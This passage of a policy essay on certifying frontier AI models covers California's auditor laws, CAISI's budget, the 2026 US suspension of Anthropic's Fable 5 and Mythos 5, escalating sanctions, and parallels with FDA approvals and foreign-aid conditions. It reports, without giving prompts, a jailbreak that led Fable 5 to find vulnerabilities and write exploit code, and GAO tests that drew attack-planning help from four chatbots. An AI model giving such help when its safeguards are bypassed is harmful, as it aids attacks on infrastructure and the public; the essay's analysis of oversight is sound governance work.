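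### Licensed verifiers and California's auditor laws

A licensed private verifier can lose its licence as well as its client. California took a first step towards licensing on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status, called independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk.

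From January 2029, auditors must register before offering or conducting an audit covered by AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out their main duties. An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The auditor must describe the audit's limitations in its report and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

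The 12-month rule covers people who move from the developer to the auditor. An employee of the auditor who hopes for a much better-paid job at the developer could be just as reluctant to offend it.

SB 813 lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the bill's text, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's status. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. These rules would catch a verifier that sold a favourable finding outright, but not one that was a little generous each year to keep a client.

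The law also requires little information about results. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes in its governance, funding and application details. It does not have to report how many companies it passed or refused, or how often a second examination contradicted its findings, though a reader would need those figures to apply Bayes' theorem.

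SB 813 expressly rules out any requirement to hire a verifier as a condition of releasing a model in California. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two laws, and the absence of such a requirement may help explain why. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it feared that California would have its own set of rules while national and international standards were still developing.

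#### What protection a certificate should buy

An early version of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model caused harm, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarised this less precisely as civil immunity. The Attorney General would have approved the private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and the certifiers would have been able to withdraw a model's certificate.

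The promise of legal protection would have drawn companies into a voluntary scheme, and a developer that submits to a demanding review might reasonably want some protection if an accident happens anyway. But the promise would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to a careless developer than to a careful one, because the careless developer expects more lawsuits.

The final law lets a court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can show that the auditor never tested the feature that caused the harm. Developers therefore still have a reason to get a good audit, but they can't rely on a bad one to escape liability.

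The law could also make certifiers pay for harm caused by their negligence. But they can't pay more than they own, which limits the threat. A catastrophe as California law defines it could cost $1 billion, which a small nonprofit could never pay. Compulsory insurance would raise the sum available, and an insurer might inspect a careless certifier before an accident. However, insurers might refuse to cover such a new risk, or charge so much that only the largest accounting firms could do the work.

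#### Plans to go further

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the verifier criteria by 1 May 2027 and the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked officials to study whether large developers should have to host verifiers on site for periodic audits.

The resulting recommendations came out in November. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes licensed verifiers who would turn the standards into tests, assess companies continually and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke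 the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. The recommendations also call for the state to consider assigning the verifiers itself.

Assignment would bring California closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. If the state also collected the fees and sent a second team to repeat some of the tests, it would have copied nearly all of that system. None of this is law, but Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

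Other states are considering parts of the same idea. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would license verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study of them, according to PolicyRisk. Ya Libnan reports that a Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backs the bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower version. Qualified reviewers are already scarce, so the fastest way to staff three reviews a year would be to license people with little experience.

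### A government institute

A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, and it can use classified intelligence that a private company can't. Evaluators can better judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous if they know what intelligence agencies have learned about people trying to make weapons. CAISI, the federal testing body, already evaluates models before launch when developers agree to it.

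CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too little to assess models systematically and calls for at least $100 million. If a full review costs $5 million, as in the earlier example, the current budget would pay for three a year. Reviewing one model from each of five developers twice a year would cost $50 million. A $100 million budget would cover that and leave $50 million for research and staff.

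Staffing is a problem as well as money. According to Sexton, observers from across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed. It also has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers. A government can build a larger team. By 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has shown that investigators can find weaknesses in AI models' safeguards without special access. In spring 2026 it covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, randomly assigning two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts. Yet the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according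 to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had made too few attempts for statistical significance and that the tests covered only a single point in time. Even so, one success is enough to disprove any developer's claim that nobody can get past its filter. The report became public only on 18 November, months after the tests, so a certifier would need to work faster.

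Government agencies may be too slow to certify AI models. Sexton points out that developers release new models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. An institute would also rarely be liable for its mistakes. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that victims could not sue the government over the FAA's alleged negligence in certifying aircraft. Pressure to be careful would instead have to come from Congress, the press and the professional pride of the institute's staff.

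### A political office-holder

Certifying a model means weighing its danger against its value to hospitals, companies and the armed forces, and many people would rather leave that to an official voters can remove than to an engineer they have never heard of. An official can also act immediately. But when presidents certified countries for foreign aid, they had many reasons to certify that had little to do with the conditions, and they would have more such reasons to certify a large AI company's models.

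A certificate is less informative when the certifier has motives other than safety. Suppose an official follows the strict certifier's advice in half of all cases and approves the developer regardless in the other half. The official would then pass 97.5% of compliant developers and 60% of non-compliant ones. A certificate would raise the estimate of compliance from 70% to about 79%, compared with 92% under the strict certifier. The certificate would be even less informative if the official sometimes refused safe models from companies that had fallen out of favour.

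Sexton sees signs of this in how the government treated Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the company's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no comparable restrictions. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why or describing what had made the model safe.

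The officials may have had a good reason, since a real flaw had been discovered and some evidence about it may have been secret. But a hospital could not tell whether the model's return meant that Anthropic had fixed the flaw or that relations with the White House had improved. The wider process that the White House has set up with AI companies has the same problem. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of its details remain confidential.

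### Who should test first

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different roles for the government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June plan, which would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Private assessors would audit companies once a year. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, is modeled on the FAA and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

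OpenAI's deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means that an underfunded CAISI would not stop or delay anyone. Khan adds that CAISI would develop some of its methods together with the companies it evaluated. There may be no alternative at first, because the companies have the models and much of the talent, but this would let them influence the test before they took it.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that they can adapt faster than an agency and are harder for a president to control. Sexton accepts both points but warns that verifiers paid by developers could become rubber stamps and would find it harder to obtain classified information. Khan doubts that the private route would be faster. The country has only about five frontier developers, and a market of qualified assessors would have to start almost from nothing, so a government team might be quicker to build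 and more independent.

That argument is strongest for biological and other weapons risks, where the government has relevant secrets and few models to test. It is weaker for checking whether a company follows its own security rules or lets an unreleased model work unsupervised. METR and the other evaluators are already embedded in two of the companies, and a new federal team would need time to learn what they know.

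Congress could use both CAISI and private evaluators without waiting for either to grow. CAISI could test for weapons risks first and assign private evaluators to the remaining tests, paying them from a fund that every large developer paid into. Developers would still pay for the testing but could no longer choose a more lenient evaluator. CAISI could then repeat some of the private evaluators' reviews. Even its present budget would pay for three full reviews a year. If the evaluators carried out ten and CAISI chose three at random to repeat, each review would have a 30% chance of being checked.

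## What happens when certification is refused

When a certifier refuses to sign, someone has to decide what happens to a model that people are already using. The US government made such a decision in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline. The suspension was discretionary and made under export law; Anthropic had no certificate to renew and had missed no published condition. It is still the clearest example so far of a government ending the release of a frontier model, and of what a developer will do to restore it.

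### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities through prompting, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to the government on Thursday night.

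On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

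Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said a 1 pm call gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In both accounts, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the order.

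The government never published a full explanation. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the reported jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, had raised national security fears. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could repair a filter, but hardening the government's systems was outside its control.

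Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. When it later tried the same tasks on other models, all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident, and that the suspension would not have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic and the source may both be right. Officials who received an alarming report from a major investor in Anthropic could not have known within hours that the flaw was minor. A pause of a few days to check would have been easy to defend, but 18 days of controls are harder to justify by the flaw alone.

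Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick suspended the model.

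### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public, although it had stronger safeguards, because the government could not choose who used it, as it could with Mythos 5.

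Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passes those to an older model, Opus 4.8.

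Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

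Anthropic does not have to show on any set date that it has kept these promises or that the classifier still works. In his letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

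Release therefore continues until an official acts. If attackers found a variation on Amazon's technique in November that worked half the time, the government would find out only if somebody noticed and reported it. A six-month certificate issued on 30 June would have required Anthropic to retest the classifier by the end of December against the methods attackers had developed by then.

The June events show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, and that losing a product gives it a strong reason to repair a fault quickly. Lutnick barred only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had not built a way to tell them apart from Americans. A legislature that wants officials to be able to restrict a model without shutting it down would have to make developers build the necessary controls beforehand.

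### Executive Order 14409 and the GPT-5.6 preview

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

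A clause in the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the suspension starkly contradicted this clause. Read strictly, the clause limits only the powers that the section creates, and Lutnick relied on export law. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would probably care little about this distinction. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the order.

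Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the public and from people defending computer systems. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6, the administration agreed to a broad launch after further testing by CAISI, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July.

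The order covers access to models before release and sets no date for examining them again afterwards. The framework that officials wrote under it might set one, but few people outside the government and the largest developers could know. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

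### Responses short of withdrawal

Within three weeks in June, the government demanded a repair, stopped all foreign access, let selected organisations back in, and finally accepted a stricter filter. A certification law could set out a similar range of responses in advance.

| Response | What happens to the released model | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to correct | It stays available during the repair | The fault is hard to exploit | Attackers may find the fault first |
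| Fine | It stays available | A report is late or incomplete | A rich developer may pay and carry on |
| Limits on users | Only approved customers keep it | Defenders need a dangerous tool | Officials choose which companies benefit |
| Limits on functions | It loses a tool or gets a stricter filter | One capability causes the danger | Harmless uses suffer too |
| Freeze on new versions | The current version stays available | The company's general safety work is poor | The current version may be the dangerous one |
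| Full withdrawal | Nobody can use it | Nothing narrower would contain the danger | Every customer loses it at once |

A certifier who found that a model could help with a biological attack only when it had access to a laboratory's ordering system could recommend cutting that connection, and students and programmers would not notice the change. If the certifier found instead that the developer had let its whole security team leave, the problem would not lie in any single function. A freeze on new versions would put pressure on the managers while letting customers keep the product they had. The freeze would need an exception for repairs, or it would prevent the developer from fixing the fault that led to the freeze.

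*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its model. A developer that lost its certificate could keep selling the model but would lose this protection. Officials would find this sanction easy to impose, but it would not remove a dangerous model from use.

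#### When withdrawal is the only sanction

An official who can only withdraw a model or leave it alone will often leave it alone. Suppose withdrawal would cost the model's customers $300 million in lost work, and a weak filter is likely to cause $50 million of harm before the developer repairs it. An official who weighs both losses equally would let the model stay. If the official could instead order the developer to switch off one feature, at a cost to customers of $10 million, the order would be well worth making. Withdrawal also costs more as more businesses rely on the model, so officials would be least likely to withdraw the most popular models.

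Developers can work this out too. In the earlier example, compliance cost $120 million a year and a breach had a 60% chance of being detected. If officials refused certification in only 30% of detected cases, at a cost to the company of $500 million, the expected loss from cheating was 0.6 × 0.3 × 500 = $90 million, so cheating was cheaper than complying. Suppose officials could restrict the model instead, at a cost to the company of $250 million, and did so in 90% of detected cases. The expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 250 = $135 million, and complying would be cheaper. The restriction would cost the company half as much as a refusal but deter it more, because officials would be three times as likely to impose it.

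The foreign aid cases fit this reasoning. The United States withheld a small part of Serbia's aid several times, but it never cut off El Salvador's military aid over the certificates of 1982 and 1983. An all-or-nothing rule also gives a developer that has failed one requirement no reason to meet the others. If a missed report and a broken filter both lead to withdrawal, a developer that has already missed the report loses nothing more by neglecting the filter.

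The government used full withdrawal in June, which shows that officials will sometimes accept the disruption it causes. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and its users could go back to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Officials also thought they faced a threat to national security. They might have hesitated longer to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for a year.

If milder sanctions are available, there is a different risk that officials will always choose the mildest. A law could reduce this risk by making sanctions escalate automatically. For example, a developer might have 14 days to repair a filter before losing the affected function, and would lose the certificate after 60 days unless the repaired version had passed its tests. Officials who wanted to be more lenient would have to intervene and explain why.

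### Drugs on sale before the proof is complete

American drug regulators have decades of experience with products that stay on sale while their benefit is still in doubt. In 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, but the drug stays on the market until the FDA does so.

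The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in this way in February 2011. The confirmatory trial took eight years, and in March 2019 the manufacturer announced that it had failed. Among about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those who received the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo.

Outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October, and a year later the FDA's drug centre formally proposed it. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which the FDA held in October 2022, and the advisers there voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew Makena on 6 April 2023, twelve years after approving it, four years after the failed trial and 30 months after the formal proposal.

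The manufacturer could argue that Makena might still help women at high risk of premature birth, because many of the women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk than those in the first. It could also point out that no other drug was approved for the same purpose. But the company could earn money from Makena for as long as it prolonged the dispute, and patients continued to receive injections that had failed their main test.

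In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before the drug is approved, and required the company to report on the trial's progress every 180 days. To withdraw an approval, the FDA must give notice and reasons, offer a meeting and a written appeal, and invite public comment, but it no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that delayed the Makena decision.

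The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and reached a final decision in February 2024, less than eight months after the proposal. Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so it had less to gain from delay than Makena's manufacturer did. It is not yet clear how well the procedure works against a company with a profitable product and good lawyers.

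The six-monthly reports resemble periodic certification, but they don't determine whether the drug may stay on sale. A company that fails to file one breaks the law, but the drug remains approved. This may be tolerable for a drug that proves useless, since the harm falls mainly on patients whose doctors can stop prescribing it. But a model that helps someone attack a power grid harms people who never chose to use it. AI developers also replace their models so often that a dispute as long as Makena's would probably outlast the model.

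The FDA has sometimes restricted a drug instead of withdrawing it. After a trial of the lung cancer drug Iressa failed to show that patients lived longer, the agency in 2005 limited the drug mainly to people who were benefiting or had benefited from it. An AI regulator could similarly close a model to new customers and give existing ones a few months to switch to another. That would suit a model that was unreliable in a hospital, but not one that any existing customer could use to build a weapon.

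### What withdrawal cannot reach

Lutnick could remove Fable 5 from use because Anthropic ran it. Anthropic could not have recalled copies of an open-weight model, so for such models a threat to block the next version may be the only sanction that still matters to the developer.

Withdrawing a hosted model may also send its users to a less guarded one. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack and its weak filter lets 2% of the requests through, so 20 people get an answer. If the government withdraws the model and 100 of the 1,000 switch to an unguarded model that answers half of such requests, 50 people get an answer. The withdrawal would still be worthwhile if the unguarded model were not capable enough to give useful answers.

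How much suspending a model reduces risk depends on the particular danger. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit demonstration. For those tasks, suspending Fable 5 did little to limit attackers. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an attacker who got past the safeguards to those abilities could not have found their equal in another model. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails in the American market.

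Withdrawing a model also harms legitimate users. Nolan reports that British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost it for two weeks, so the suspension may have made some computers easier to attack.

Few customers had prepared for this. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts do not provide for an 18-day suspension. It is much longer than the brief outages for which suppliers give credits, but perhaps too short to let the customer cancel. The firm advises customers to negotiate terms for government-ordered shutdowns and to make sure they can switch to another model.

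A regulator could make withdrawal less harmful by requiring each developer to keep an older, certified model ready to take over. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic already sends it to Opus 4.8. A hospital that relied on the withdrawn model would then have a somewhat worse service instead of none, and an official who knew this would be more willing to refuse a certificate. The older model would need its own current certificate, since attackers may have learned to get past its filters too.

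### The objection that officials will abuse the power

A president who can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish an opponent. The administration and Anthropic were already fighting in court when the suspension came. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute. Because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was meant as punishment.

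People with very different politics share this worry. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it imagines a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the libertarian Cato Institute fears that officials could punish a company for a model they considered "too woke". It notes that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate.

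Secret rules can also favour large companies, even if nobody intends to punish the others, because a small developer cannot prepare for a test that only its competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the White House framework.

Periodic certification could make this problem worse, because every renewal gives an official another chance to ask for a favour. A president who wanted a model to avoid criticising him could ask when its certificate was about to expire. But a scheme that examined every large developer under the same conditions and on a fixed schedule would make unequal treatment easier to see. Lutnick singled out one company, and nobody outside the government could compare its test results with anyone else's.

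#### Criteria and reasons

Published criteria would limit an official most if they also required the official to certify any developer that met them. Six days after the suspension, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standards he had applied, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to restore access (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A developer should be able to find the answers to such questions before it launches a model.

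Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft criteria for assessing jailbreaks. Their proposal scores a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could start from these four measures and set its own thresholds, but it should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it will judge.

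Written reasons would have helped Anthropic know what to fix. Some evidence about hackers or foreign intelligence services has to stay secret, so the government could give the full reasons to a judge and to the developer's staff with security clearances, and publish a summary. Even from a short summary, the public could have learned whether the order was based on the Amazon report, suspected Chinese access or something else.

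#### Appeals and time limits

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, so the Cato Institute goes a little too far when it argues that a company cannot turn to the courts if the government keeps its reasoning secret. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the case raised serious questions. The Commerce Department had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. It also applied rules about foreign military intelligence to every foreign national in the world, which it had never done before. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

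But courts are slow for AI. Anthropic had its models back in 18 days, before most lawsuits would have reached a first hearing. An appeal helps only if a judge or an independent panel can decide within days, and the law must also settle whether the model stays available during the appeal. Keeping it available lets the developer gain from delay, as Makena's manufacturer did, while keeping it off gives the official leverage, because a company losing millions of dollars a day may agree to anything. The law could keep a model off during an appeal only when the official can point to a specific danger of mass harm, and otherwise let it stay available with restrictions.

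Time limits would further reduce the pressure on the developer. Lutnick's order had no end date, so Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing how long its best product might be unavailable. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have limited provisional orders to 45 days. That limit would not have shortened the June suspension, but Anthropic could have refused an improper demand and waited for the order to expire. The Commerce Department would have had to produce its evidence to keep the models offline longer.

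## How certification turns into a formality

A certification scheme can continue on schedule long after people stop expecting a refusal. The developer still submits its file and the official still signs, but the company runs no extra tests because of the review. El Salvador's aid certificates soon reached this point. Lenders to poor countries have attached conditions to thousands of payments, and economists have used the lenders' records to study how the threat to withhold money loses its force.

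### Why officials do not carry out the threat

Suppose a lender promises a government money in instalments in return for economic reforms, and the government does not reform. Stopping the money will not produce the reforms, and it will hurt people the lender wanted to help, so the lender pays. A government that expects this has little reason to reform.

*When is foreign aid policy credible* (Svensson, 1997) models this problem, which economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. Donors in the model give more where need is greater, so a government that reduces poverty can expect less aid. Conditions help only if the donor can bind itself in advance to pay more for good results than for bad ones.

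Officials may also pay for reasons other than kindness. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done*, points out that most donors commit money to a country and later decide separately whether to pay it. By then the money has no other use, so an official who withholds it gains nothing. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, cites interviews at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where only 2% of respondents said promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Many country departments there paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle.

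A decider's choice at the renewal date can be written as a simple condition. Let H be what refusal costs the decider, B the harm that refusal prevents now, and R the value of being known to carry out threats. The decider refuses only if

B + R ≥ H

Suppose H is $300 million and B is $50 million. A regulator that expects to make 20 more renewal decisions, and thinks a reputation for firmness will prevent $20 million of harm each time, estimates R at $400 million and refuses to renew the certificate. An official who will leave after two more decisions may estimate R at only $40 million and renew it.

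### Did missed conditions cost governments money?

Svensson's 2003 paper used data on about 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which governments receive loans in return for economic reforms. The share of the promised money that lenders paid out during the reform period was uncorrelated with whether the government carried out the reforms.

In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2021) looked for possible exceptions. He studied World Bank payments to 97 countries with such loans between 1984 and 2005. He classed a country as a friend of the United States, the Bank's most influential member, if it had sided with Washington more often in United Nations votes the State Department called important than in votes overall during the previous year. In his data, 87% of observations met this generous test.

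For the other countries, inflation 20 percentage points higher was associated with about $16 million less in World Bank payments, or 13% of the $119 million paid in a typical year. Devaluing the currency was a common loan condition, and those that did not devalue also received less. Among friends, Kilby found no significant link between payments and either measure. The same broad pattern appeared in both halves of the period, but not in years when a country had only project loans, which depend less on policy changes.

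Kilby could not see the conditions of each loan, so he used inflation and exchange rates as proxies. He also tested whether the Bank kept lending out of pity, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. If it did, countries with more poverty, war or natural disasters should have received a larger share of the money it had promised them, but he found little sign of that. His results suggest that the Bank could enforce its conditions but did so mainly where the United States, its most powerful member, had no reason to object.

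They may also help explain Svensson's result. When Kilby pooled friends with other countries, he too found no significant link between inflation and payments. If a lender is lenient with most borrowers, its strictness with a few may not show up in the average.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, reviews each loan programme at set dates before it releases more money, and it often stops paying. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) examined 668 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2009 and counted an interruption when a review was more than 90 or 180 days late, depending on the type of loan. By that measure, 371 programmes (56%) were interrupted and 241 (36%) never resumed.

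Some of those interruptions had causes other than a broken promise. Reinsberg and colleagues describe an earlier study that attributed 33 of 51 interruptions to governments' failure to follow agreed policies, ten to the breakdown of the government and eight to disagreements about future reforms. Even so, a lender's threat to interrupt a programme is credible when it interrupts more than half of them.

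The evidence on favouritism at the IMF is mixed. Reinsberg and colleagues found that voting with the United States did not significantly change the risk of a permanent interruption. Kilby cites research on Africa that found shorter interruptions for countries that mattered to the United States, France or Britain.

### When the government needs the developer

The United States has only about five frontier developers, and its government is a customer as well as a possible regulator. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for selected users, including federal agencies, before it restored Fable 5. The department had a good reason for this order, since it could control who used Mythos 5, but a government that needed the model for its own work would probably have done the same.

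Each hospital or business that starts relying on a model also adds to H, and this reliance can begin within days of a launch, as it did with Fable 5 in Britain.

Competition with China can affect both sides of the condition. If a Chinese model can do the same dangerous work, withdrawing an American one prevents less harm, so B is smaller. Kimi K2.7, for example, could do this with the exploit behind the June suspension. Officials will also estimate a higher H if they fear that the withdrawal will help a Chinese competitor. If no Chinese model is as capable, B is larger, but the government also has more reason to keep the American model for its own defence.

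None of this stopped the government in June, so American officials are not yet too dependent to refuse, at least when a model is new.

### How waivers become routine

Some governments fail to meet loan conditions because they cannot. Dollar and Svensson, in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, analysed 220 programmes and concluded that success depended on domestic politics. Lenders' efforts made no difference once the researchers accounted for lenders possibly adjusting their effort to a programme's prospects. Mosley, Noorbakhsh and Paloni found that compliance in sub-Saharan Africa also depended on a country's income, its stability during the programme and the state of the world economy.

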